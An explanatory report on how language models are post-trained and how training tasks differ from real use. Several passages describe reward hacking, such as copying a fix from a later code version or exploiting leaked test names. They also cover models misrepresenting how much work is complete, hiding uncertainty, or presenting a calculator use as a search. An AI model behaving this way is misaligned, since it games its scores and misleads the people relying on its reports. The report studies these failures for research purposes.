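# The gap between the tasks AI models are trained on and the tasks they are used for

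## Training tasks, real use and how they differ

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing. Its developer then trains it further to make it useful and well behaved, a stage called post-training. Much of post-training is practice on tasks the developer chose. People may use the finished model for quite different tasks.

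Suppose a model has to fix a bug in some software. The developer supplies the code and a set of unit tests, short programs that each check whether one part of the code does what it should. After the model edits the code, the tests quickly produce a score that hardly anyone would dispute. Now suppose a finance director uploads payroll files, supplier contracts and board minutes and asks for a plan to restructure the company. No such test exists for the plan. Two experienced consultants might disagree about it, its consequences would take a year or more to appear, and the company is unlikely to share its files for training models.

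### How post-training works

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and scoring. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe how the cycle works. The model receives a prompt that sets a task and attempts it, usually many times. A grader, which is typically a program or another model but can be a human, scores each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the strategies behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, rates each attempt only relative to other attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always solves or always fails.

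Most attempts also need an environment, the simulated setting in which the model works. The environment determines which actions the model can take and what their effects are. Barber and Denain's examples include a code repository, a copy of the Airbnb website on which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates, and a copy of Excel in which it must build a pivot table. A mathematics problem often needs no environment.

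Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, write the aim of such training as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a task from the developer's collection D, y for an attempt at x by the model π with those weights, and r for the attempt's score. The algorithm searches for the weights that give the highest average score over D. Tasks outside D do not enter the formula, so the model's behavior on them is a by-product of training on D.

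### Where the score comes from

The simplest source of a score is an automatic check, in which a program compares the model's answer with a known answer or runs a test. Developers call this score a verifiable reward, and they call training on it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open model whose developers applied the method to mathematics and to instructions that a program can check were followed, such as a word limit. By the end of 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was describing RLVR as the new major stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

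A check of this kind doesn't measure everything that makes a solution good. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions will probably pass a given set of unit tests, even though some are better engineered than others. Models also find ways to get a high score without doing what the task's author intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In a code repository, for instance, a model may look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix.

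When no program can check the answer, a developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate human judgement. People compare responses and mark the ones they prefer, and the reward model learns from these choices to score whole responses without a reference answer. Training on its scores is one form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model makes mistakes, however, and the trained model learns from those too. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which every prompt had an unambiguous automatic check, so the developers didn't need a reward model whose noise might swamp the training signal. That requirement excludes tasks such as writing a restructuring plan, which no program can check in this way.

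A rubric is a written list of criteria for an open-ended task, like the marking scheme for an exam essay. The grader, usually another language model, decides whether the response meets each criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer, and to label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

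Plesner and colleagues turn the verdicts into a score by adding up the weights of the criteria that the response meets and dividing by the total of the positive weights. An invented rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about medication, and minus 4 for naming a dose without knowing the patient's age. A response that recommends the ambulance but also names a dose scores (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125. A response that does both desirable things and avoids the error scores 1. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this kind of score as a proxy for quality. If the rubric leaves something out, or the grader misjudges a criterion, the score can rise without the answer improving.

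Developers combine these methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a single model trained with rule-based checkers for logic and code, a reward model that compared responses with a fixed reference response where no check was possible, and a rubric for research reports.

### Two distributions

The training distribution is the mix of tasks used in post-training, meaning the kinds of task and the share of each. The deployment distribution is the mix of tasks in real use. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Coverage is the extent to which the training distribution includes the kinds of task people bring to the model.

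A developer might devote 70 per cent of a model's training to code, 20 per cent to mathematics and 10 per cent to letters, while users want code 30 per cent of the time, letters 50 per cent and advice on family quarrels 20 per cent. The training gives little weight to letters and does not cover family quarrels at all. More practice of the existing kind might fix the letters, but the quarrels need a new kind of training task and a way to score it.

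Distribution shift is an old worry in machine learning. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* warns of models that do very well on test data and then fail badly when the data in deployment change. With language models, it is also hard to know where the training distribution ends. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a network that has learned from forks with three to five tines and is shown one with six. The material, handle and lighting are familiar, but the number of tines is new. A commenter on the essay doubted that even this picture carries over to text, and had asked researchers for a couple of years without finding a good way to tell what is inside the distribution and what is outside. Any estimate of coverage is therefore somewhat vague, because it depends on which similarities one takes to matter.

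### How real use departs from the training tasks

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues say in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) that post-training on a curated set of tasks inevitably leaves some difference between the training tasks and real use. Four features of real use account for much of this difference.

**The task is hard to grade.** Nobody can score the result both easily and reliably. For example, a model can write an eating plan to lower someone's blood pressure in seconds, but finding out whether it works takes months. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that how easily developers can train AI on a task depends on how easily they can verify the result. Ideally, everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the checks track quality closely,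 and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Karpathy, in another passage that Willison reproduced, adds that a model can only practise a task that can be reset. Restructuring a company doesn't meet this requirement, because the company can't return to the same starting point for each attempt.

Wei points out that preparation can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition. Rubrics extend the same idea to open-ended work, but *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, still says that the vast majority of real-world tasks can't be checked automatically. Plesner and colleagues trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions and found that two low-cost graders came, on average, within one to three points of the best grader they tried. Since language models with rubrics also judged the outcome,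 the experiment supports choosing low-cost rubric grading over more expensive rubric grading, but it doesn't show whether the rubrics capture what a patient or client needs.

**Real use is private.** If a personnel officer pastes an employee's sickness record into the company's AI account and asks for a letter about returning to work, the developer will not train on that exchange by default. OpenAI (*Business data privacy, security, and compliance*) and Anthropic (*Is my data used for model training?*) both make this commitment to business customers, though Anthropic makes exceptions for conversations that customers submit as feedback or otherwise choose to share. Consumer accounts have different rules.

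Researchers call a deployed model's real conversations and agent sessions production traffic. In an agent session, the model carries out a series of steps with tools. Developers can study only a selection of this traffic. For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. Outsiders generally see no production traffic, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). A developer can invent a sickness record for a model to practise on, but it has no easy way to check how closely the record resembles what personnel officers really send.

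**The task is specialised or rare.** Suppose a volunteer at a small museum wants to move the catalogue out of a database program that its maker abandoned in the 1990s. A single training task typically costs hundreds of dollars or more, so it is hard to see who would build one for this. Developers have good reason to spend the money on work that many customers need. Yet there are a great many unusual requests like this one, even though each is rare.

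**Real use comes later than training.** A taxpayer may ask in April about a deduction that parliament changed in March, when the model finished its training in January. The ways people use models also change. OpenAI lists new tools, product changes, world events and the seasons among the things that can make past conversations a poor guide to future ones. Sheahan and Carroll took public conversations from 2023 and 2024, had recent OpenAI models write new final replies, and used the failures they found to predict failure rates in current use. For three recent models, the predictions were off by a factor of roughly three on average. For the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agent work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Age is only part of the explanation, because the old conversations are mostly short chats. Sheahan and Carroll used them as test prompts, but training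 tasks presumably age in much the same way.

The restructuring plan has all of these problems, and solving one does not solve the others. If the finance director agreed to share the files, the developer would have a realistic task but still no reliable way to score it.

### Ability and conduct

Suppose the model does write the plan. It needs ability to get the redundancy costs right and to notice that a supplier contract forbids early exit. If it could not open two of the files, whether it admits this or writes as though it had read them is a matter of conduct, meaning how a model behaves apart from what it is able to do. Sheahan and Carroll's list of failures to look for includes several about conduct, such as misrepresenting how much work is complete and concealing uncertainty. One entry, "calculator hacking", refers to a model that may well have got its sum right but used a web browser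 tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search.

A bad result does not always show whether a model is unable to do a task or able but not doing it. Barzdukas and colleagues taught a small model two patterns of response to multiple-choice questions. In one pattern it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B; in the other it did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on A alone. Accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while accuracy on B fell from 40 per cent to zero. Training had selected the pattern that refuses B, so the model no longer answered those questions even though it still could. Because the researchers had planted both patterns, the experiment shows that such a split is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

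There is also some reason to expect a model's abilities to carry over from training to real use better than its conduct does. Breaking a problem into steps raises the score on almost any task, so almost any collection of tasks will strengthen the habit. But admitting that it hasn't read a file raises a model's score only where the grader can notice that the file wasn't read. This argument is based on how scoring works and needs testing.

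### Why developers rely on generalisation

Developers cannot train a model on every task it will be used for, because each request combines a subject, a purpose, a set of documents and a person's circumstances, and there are too many combinations to list. They therefore rely on generalisation, expecting the model to apply what it learns from training tasks to other tasks.

They have some grounds for doing so. *RLVE* (2025) compared training on collections of environments of four sizes, and larger collections consistently gave better results in environments the model had not seen. However, all of those environments had automatic checks, so the paper did not test whether the gains carry over to work that is hard to grade. A founder of a company that builds environments also told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities.

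Several kinds of evidence help show how far this reliance is justified. Developers' accounts describe what goes into training, though companies keep much of it private. Usage records show what people ask for, but seldom whether the answers helped them. Theoretical work can identify the conditions under which success on one distribution of tasks guarantees anything about another. Controlled experiments are the best way to establish causes, but they usually involve small models or artificial tasks. Tests on real work are closer to actual use, though someone must first make the work gradable. Observing deployed models shows how they behave in use, but only if the behaviour is common enough to measure. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Trials of training on more realistic tasks can show whether narrowing the gap helps.

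## How developers choose training tasks

The companies that make the leading models seldom describe how they choose training tasks, so much of what outsiders know comes from people in the industry. In early 2026, Barber and Denain spoke with nine people at environment startups, newer AI companies and leading laboratories, and received written answers from another nine. Some developers also publish technical reports that give counts and methods. The interviews and reports both show that developers strongly prefer tasks that a program can score, largely for reasons of simple arithmetic.

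### The market for tasks

Mathematics and coding tasks came first, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that they were still the most plentiful. Mathematics may now be becoming less prominent. Coding remains prominent, and its environments now more closely resemble a programmer's workplace, with an issue tracker and a code editor as well as the code. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) also found that coding environments were in the highest demand.

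The main area of growth was routine work in business software, such as filing an expense report, updating a customer's record or making slides from a brief. One founder expected this category to "explode" during 2026, because laboratories concentrate on tasks that are both valuable and quantifiable. Expense reports are easy to score, since a program can compare each field with the correct entry. Slides are harder to score, and it is unclear from the overall growth in office tasks how many are similarly difficult.

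Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A particularly complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. The environment costs extra. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI bought hundreds to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites on a user's behalf. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service, can cost around $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

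These prices give developers a reason to choose widely used software. One copy of a program can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 environment adds $1,000 to the cost of each task if the developer builds 300 tasks in it, but $100,000 if the developer can think of only three worth training on.

The developer also pays for the computing needed to train on a task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this cost by assuming that a model attempts a task 64 times and produces 500,000 tokens, or fragments of text, in each attempt. At $15 per million tokens, the attempts cost $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. They concluded that saving money on the task itself makes little sense, and predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks. The $15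 is also a retail price, which may be more than a developer gives up by using its own machines. About half a year later, most of the prices that Barber and Denain heard were still below the prediction.

Anonymity let the interviewees talk about confidential contracts, but it prevents readers from checking who said what. Founders who sell environments have an interest in describing demand as strong and quality as worth paying for. They may also know little about what happens after the sale. One said it would be hard to tell whether customers used the environments for reinforcement learning or to produce example solutions. Interviews with eighteen people chosen for their access cannot establish what share of any model's training went to coding or office work. They are most useful as evidence of what buyers ask for and of prices, for which several people independently gave similar figures.

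### Tasks that a model rarely solves

Buyers ask for difficult tasks that the model can still sometimes solve. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 to 3 per cent of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

The reason lies in how group-based algorithms such as GRPO assign credit. In the version that *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages what the model did. Suppose one attempt in a group of 64 succeeds and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 1/64, so the success has an advantage of 63/64 and each failure has one of −1/64. If all 64 fail, every advantage is zero.

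For a task with pass rate *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model passes a task 2 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73 per cent. The model therefore learns nothing from roughly a quarter of these groups of attempts, though the developer pays for them all. With 16 attempts per task, the number that the chipmaker NVIDIA used for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chance falls to 28 per cent. At a pass rate of 0.2 per cent, the chance is only 12 per cent even with 64 attempts.

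A task that the model never solves may be impossible, perhaps because its author left out a necessary file. The developer can't tell from the scores alone whether the task is impossible or just too hard, and may have to pay a person to attempt it. DeepSeek avoided this problem in one set of synthetic tasks by keeping only those that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would instead include some tasks that the model hasn't solved yet, because it may learn to solve them during training.

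Rubrics reduce the problem of identical scores. Two poor restructuring plans might score 0.2 and 0.3, which gives the algorithm a difference to learn from. It learns something useful only if the higher-scoring plan is actually better.

### Errors by the grader

When successes are rare, even a grader with a small error rate can spoil the training signal by rewarding more failures than successes. For example, a model might make 1,000 attempts at tasks that it solves 2 per cent of the time. The grader passes all 20 successes, but it also passes 3 per cent of the 980 failures, which is about 29 attempts. Only about 40 per cent of the rewarded attempts are real successes. If the model solved the tasks half the time, the same grader would pass 500 successes and 15 failures, so about 97 per cent of the rewarded attempts would be real successes.

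In general, if the grader passes a fraction *f* of failures, the share of rewarded attempts that are real is

$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

If a model succeeds on 2 per cent of its attempts at a task, a grader can wrongly pass no more than about one failed attempt in 440 if nine in ten rewards are to go to real successes. Well-designed unit tests might be that accurate, but a panel of consultants judging restructuring plans almost certainly would not be.

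Grading errors matter more when they are consistent than when they are random. If the grader passes unrelated bad answers by chance, training pushes the model in many directions, and some of the effect averages out. But if one trick reliably gets bad answers past the grader, training makes the trick more common, and its share of the rewards grows. This is one reason Barber and Denain's interviewees put resistance to reward hacking first among the qualities they look for. One founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

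Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) show in *Avalon-M1* that even automatic graders need a lot of repair. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a model in 147 environments and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Nearly all the environments they took from public sources caused problems. One coding collection revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct fix in the project's history. To find these faults, the team inspected the three best attempts in each environment and looked for large clusters of attempts with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a fixed answer earned points without any work. These checks depend on being able to establish what a correct result is, so scoring errors are much harder to detect in a task like writing a restructuring plan.

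The calculation applies to all-or-nothing scores on tasks that a model rarely solves, so it does not rule out every imperfect grader. The low-cost graders that Plesner and colleagues found adequate gave partial credit. Developers can also reduce the harm from grading errors by choosing easier tasks, although the model has less to learn from them.

### Making work checkable

Developers can also change the training tasks, which DeepSeek now treats as more valuable than improving the training algorithm. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of the gains from post-training to the scale, diversity and verifiability of the tasks and environments, though it doesn't separate the effects of the three.

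In coding, this requirement excludes much of the available material. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project, SWE-rebench, that began with about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a piece of software. Among other conditions, it kept only changes that resolved a described problem and added or altered a test. At least one test then had to fail before the change and pass after it. This left 21,336 tasks, or fewer than 5 per cent. The process would not capture work such as rewriting a confusing manual or talking a colleague out of an unnecessary feature. DeepSeek's newer process has a similar requirement. An AI agent builds a task only if it first decides that the project can run in an isolated container and that a program can verify the work.

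For everyday tasks, DeepSeek created both the tasks and the means of checking the answers. In one example from *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a traveller wants a three-day itinerary starting from Hangzhou, with no city, hotel, attraction or restaurant repeated. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner must together cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants must have at least four stars, and the afternoon attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. Different rules apply if the hotel is cheaper. The model has to search through many combinations to find a valid plan, but a program can easily check a finished one.

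To build these tasks, an AI agent first filled a database with information from the internet and wrote tools for searching it. It then wrote an easy task, a solution and a program to verify the solution. Finally, it made the task harder step by step, updating the solution and the verifier each time.

The synthetic travel-planning task gives a model practice in satisfying stated constraints. Real travellers may also want to know whether the second day will exhaust a six-year-old, or whether an attraction is worth the journey, and the task doesn't include these judgements. If researchers measured coverage by subject, they would count travel planning as covered, even though much of what makes a travel plan good never affected the score.

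Developers can still use tasks that are hard to grade in post-training through supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to imitate examples of good work, so nobody has to score the model's own attempts. Barber and Denain heard that this is more practical when good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. For example, a lab could pay consultants to write 200 restructuring plans and train the model to produce similar ones. The model would learn what such plans look like, but it would get no feedback on plans of its own.

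### What published recipes disclose

The developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, tend to publish more than their closed competitors. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the number of tasks DeepSeek used to train the model as an agent: 50,275 for searching the web, 24,667 for repairing software, 5,908 for solving problems by running code, and 4,417 for everything else, including travel planning. Search and software repair make up 88 per cent of the total. The prompts came from the internet or from other models, not from real user interactions. Most of these tasks had an answer or test to check against, but DeepSeek added an unstated number of search tasks scored with rubrics.

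*Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists a wider range of domains for its reinforcement learning, including office work, software engineering, search, mathematics, science, safety and chat. For supervised fine-tuning, NVIDIA prepared about 3.7 million examples of mathematics other than proofs and 3.5 million of competitive programming, compared with about 135,000 for safety. These counts don't show how much weight each domain had in training, because a developer can repeat a small collection or use only part of a large one, but they do show which kinds of examples are easy to produce in bulk.

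Training on a broader range of tasks can also weaken the learning signal for each domain. NVIDIA found that this happened as it added environments, because each domain contributed fewer examples to any one step of training. It responded by training more than ten specialist models and using them to teach the final one. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the model family, committed the company to releasing its recipes and all the data it had the right to redistribute, a broader promise of openness than most developers made.

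Zarov and colleagues give the clearest breakdown by sector:

| Sector | Environments | Available tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software and IT | 48 | 91,483 |
| Science and education | 22 | 1,864,593 |
| Financial services | 21 | 10,116 |
| Life sciences and healthcare | 16 | 20,552 |
| Information and media | 15 | 198,425 |
| Recreation and games | 13 | 5,452 |
| Professional services | 8 | 10,619 |
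| Industry and infrastructure | 4 | 199 |

The large number for finance partly reflects the staff's own expertise. The model was also trained on only 30,509 of the about 2.2 million available tasks, or 1.4 per cent.

An algorithm made much of that selection. The probability of drawing environment *i* was

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{|g_i|/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{|g_j|/\tau}}$$

where *g* is the recent trend in the environment's average score, in standard deviations per training step, and τ was set to 0.1. An environment with a trend of 0.1 was therefore about 2.7 times as likely to come up as one whose score was standing still. Within an environment, the system gave low priority to tasks on which all the attempts had scored alike. Both rules direct computing power to tasks from which the model is currently learning. Neither takes account of how often people need the work done, so an important kind of task on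 which scores refuse to move would gradually receive less practice.

Some developers have started to choose tasks with users in mind. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) used the Standard Occupational Classification, the US government's list of occupations, to spread its general tasks across many kinds of job. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, employees and partner organisations volunteered records of their own work with the model, and DeepSeek built simulated tools and training tasks based on the model's failures. This is a considerable change from the previous year's invented prompts, though an AI company's staff and partners may use a model differently from the public.

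The reports are least informative about scoring. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that programs and tests score the tasks that are easy to verify and a model guided by rubrics scores the rest, but its account of the method does not give the proportions. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* names its domains but not the share of training that each received. Readers can therefore learn that a model practised chat and office work, but not how much.

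### What closed companies keep private

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose less about their leading models. They do not publish how many environments and tasks they use, what share of training each domain receives, or what proportions are scored by programs, rubrics and reward models. Secrecy has commercial value, and Barber and Denain list keeping training priorities confidential among the reasons companies build environments themselves. Most of the suppliers that Kourabi and Patel discuss also keep their environments closed and sell them under exclusive contracts.

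Reports about developers' purchases offer some clues to how they choose training tasks. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, concentrates on code and is expanding into computer use and biology. They think OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. According to Barber and Denain, The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. These accounts of purchases and plans don't show how much a company uses each environment, which could range from a single experiment to every training run.

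Without the shares, nobody outside these companies can calculate how well their training covers real use. The open reports are an uncertain guide to what closed companies do. Closed companies have more money for expensive tasks and can study far more user conversations, so their mix could be much broader than DeepSeek's or General Reasoning's. It could also have a larger share of coding tasks, since their customers pay for code.

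### Whether AI first learns what is easy to check

Wei's "verifier's law" is a forecast that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. His main reason is that fast, accurate checks let a network take many learning steps and get a lot of information from each.

In *Verifiability*, Karpathy wrote that the best way to predict which jobs computers would change in the 1980s was to ask whether someone could specify the procedure in advance, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, he proposed asking whether someone can verify the result. If nobody can, models would have to improve through generalisation or through imitation, which he considered weaker. He therefore expected creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

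Events in mathematics since then fit the forecast. Zarov and colleagues mention that OpenAI used around 10,000 AI agents at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. But progress in checkable fields is weak evidence that checkability caused it. Coding has automatic tests, but it also has plenty of public material to learn from and customers willing to pay. The founder who described what laboratories look for named value as well as measurability, and their effects are hard to separate by watching which fields advance. Wei also gives no scale for how verifiable a task is, so his law is more a rule of thumb than a measured relationship.

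The main reply is that graders for open-ended work are improving, so more tasks can be checked. *DeepSeek-V4* describes replacing the conventional reward model with the language model being trained, which judges answers by reasoning about them using a rubric. Training improves its judging along with its answers, and DeepSeek reports that the method needs few human judgements. However, a model that overlooks a legal problem when writing a contract may overlook it again when scoring one.

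*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) offers some support. It applied reinforcement learning to the open-ended task of building small applications, such as games and visualisations. The base model passed 9 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, supervised fine-tuning raised this to 27 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 41 per cent. In that last stage, the pass rate rose in five of the six categories but fell from 32 to 24 per cent for practical tools. Applications are also a favourable case, because a grader can run one and see what happens, which is not possible with a restructuring plan.

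Wei accepts that preparation can make a task easier to verify, so the disagreement is about how much it can help. Better rubrics can capture more of what experts look for in a plan, but the plan's results still take just as long to appear. Kourabi and Patel report that developers are spending more on some work without clear answers, including photography, music and design, though coding remains in greater demand.

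### The pull of benchmarks

Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method. Wei observes that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past decade consist of tasks that are easy to verify. Reinforcement learning favours the same kinds of task, and public benchmark scores give developers a reason to improve at them. Developers can also use benchmark tasks as a pattern for new training tasks. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) says that laboratories build training environments close to the areas that benchmarks test.

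Benchmarks influenced NVIDIA's choice of the training tasks described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, but did not determine all of them. NVIDIA worked with data suppliers to prepare questions that require 50 to 100 web searches, and recorded example solutions in the software it had set up for BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether models can find obscure facts. It also took some starting material for its graphics-chip programming tasks from a benchmark. But NVIDIA deliberately generated other tasks for situations that existing benchmarks represented poorly.

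The trade in training environments strengthens the connection between benchmarks and training tasks. Barber and Denain note that Prime Intellect, a company that hosts public environments, pays outside programmers to build environments based on well-known benchmarks. A researcher told them that the best people to design training tasks are probably those who "create benchmarks that actually get used".

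A benchmark score can become misleading even if the developer never trains on the test questions. A model can practise thousands of similar questions and really improve at them, while its score becomes a poorer guide to how well it does other tasks. Suppose a developer adds 10,000 software repair tasks to training because a repair benchmark appears in every product announcement. The score rises, and programmers with well-tested code may benefit. But a finance director who asks the model for a restructuring plan may get one no better than before, and no prominent score would show this.

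## Records of how AI is used

The largest records of AI use come from AI developers, who sort samples of about a million conversations into categories and publish each category's share. People mostly ask chatbots for advice, information and help with writing. Coding and mathematics dominate many published training recipes, but they make up a small part of ChatGPT's personal use and a larger part of Claude's.

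### What people ask ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) draws on one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly sampled conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. To protect privacy, no researcher read the messages. One program removed personal details, and then a language model assigned each message to one of 24 categories, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. The model's input also included up to ten earlier messages, because many messages are unclear on their own. In the paper's invented example, "10 more" makes sense only after a request for three cultural activities to do with teenagers.

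By mid-2025, about 29 per cent of messages were for practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice, health and fitness questions and brainstorming. Writing and seeking information each made up about 24 per cent, and technical help only about 5 per cent. Over the whole period, programming accounted for 4.2 per cent of messages and mathematical calculation for 3 per cent.

The distinction between information and guidance roughly matches whether a program can check the answer. In an example from Chatterji and colleagues, the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon are information, and a workout plan for one runner's goals and current fitness is guidance. The qualifying times are the same for everyone who asks, so a program could compare the model's answer with the published table, but the workout plan has no published answer. Much of the writing is also hard to grade. About two-thirds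 of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, summarise, translate or otherwise rework text that the user supplied, and whether a revised complaint to a landlord has the right tone, for example, depends partly on the landlord.

OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data release. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) covers July 2024 to September 2026 and classifies a million messages a month from adults with personal accounts. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines all 24 of its files. Practical guidance was the largest topic in September 2026, at 28.1 per cent. Writing had fallen from 34.1 per cent in July 2024 to 21.4 per cent, and programming, mathematics and data analysis together from 13.5 to 4.6 per cent.

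A type of use can grow even as its share of messages shrinks. Chatterji and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic at 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later. Over roughly the same period, technical help fell from 12 to 5 per cent of messages, but because total traffic grew, the number of such messages rose from about 54 million a day to about 130 million. Programmers have also moved to other products, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which Signals leaves out. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest among people who aren't software developers.

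About a third of the requests in the newest Signals data are about work, and many of these would be hard to score. Rijo (2026) reports in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* that decisions accounted for 21.6 per cent of work requests in the United States. Advice rose from 5.5 to 9.0 per cent in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7 per cent. The finance director's restructuring plan is an unusually large example of a common kind of request.

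### Coding in Claude's records

For the March report in its Anthropic Economic Index series, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February and matched them to tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves. On Claude.ai, the company's chat product, 35 per cent of conversations matched tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, which employ about 4 per cent of American workers.

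The June report, the latest in the series, sorts conversations by what Claude produced (Anthropic, 2026). In Anthropic's chat product and in Cowork, which handles longer agent tasks, 17 per cent of conversations ended in an explanation, 15 per cent in a document or report, and 11 per cent in guidance. About a sixth ended in code or other technical work. This is much less than the 35 per cent reported for computing tasks, partly because that figure counts the tasks people brought to Claude rather than what it produced. For example, a programmer who asks why a query runs slowly has a computing task but may receive an explanation instead of code.

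Figures from different companies can also be hard to compare because they count different sets of conversations. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their 4.2 per cent for programming on ChatGPT with 33 per cent in an earlier study of Claude, but the Claude study counted only conversations that might involve an occupational task. Technical help made up just over 10 per cent of work messages on ChatGPT, so the difference is closer to threefold than eightfold. Most of the remaining difference probably reflects who uses each product.

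| Record | What the share counts | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| ChatGPT personal accounts, 2024–25 | Messages about programming | 4.2% |
| ChatGPT personal accounts, September 2026 | Messages about programming, mathematics or data analysis | 4.6% |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | Conversations matching computer and mathematical occupations | 35% |
| Claude chat and Cowork, June 2026 report | Conversations producing code or technical work | about 17% |
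| DeepSeek-V3.2 agent training | Tasks repairing software or solving problems with code | 36% |

These figures all count conversations, so a two-line question counts as much as an afternoon's work. In the June report, work conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. At those rates, if 5 conversations in 100 built apps and the other 95 produced explanations, the apps would account for about 44 per cent of the tokens. A developer who plans training around computing costs or revenue could see far more demand for code than one who counts conversations.

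### Use beside training tasks

Some training tasks are closer to ordinary use than the emphasis on code suggests. Web search made up 59 per cent of the agent tasks that DeepSeek listed for V3.2, and seeking information is one of the most common topics on ChatGPT. But the training searches are deliberately difficult, while people often want a recipe or a comparison of two vacuum cleaners.

The difference is widest in mathematics. NVIDIA prepared millions of mathematics examples, but calculation makes up 3 per cent of ChatGPT messages, and much of that is presumably simpler than the problems in the training set. Advice is the largest topic in the ChatGPT records, but the published recipes contain very little detail about how developers train for it.

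Comparing each task's share of training with its share of use shows where developers depend most on generalisation, and advice is the clearest case. Unequal shares don't prove that the training is badly chosen. A model may need a lot of practice to repair software and very little to write a polite email. Developers may also train on mathematics because they expect careful reasoning to help with other tasks.

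Sorting training tasks by occupation, as the developers of IQuest-Q1 did, brings the mix closer to the working population, but it may still miss how people divide their work. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 16.8 per cent of work messages on ChatGPT concerned tasks that historically belong to an occupation other than the user's, such as a shop owner writing an advertisement. These were 43.5 per cent of all the messages specific to some occupation, so only about 39 per cent of work messages were occupation-specific. A set of tasks sorted by occupation would have no obvious place for the other 61 per cent or so.

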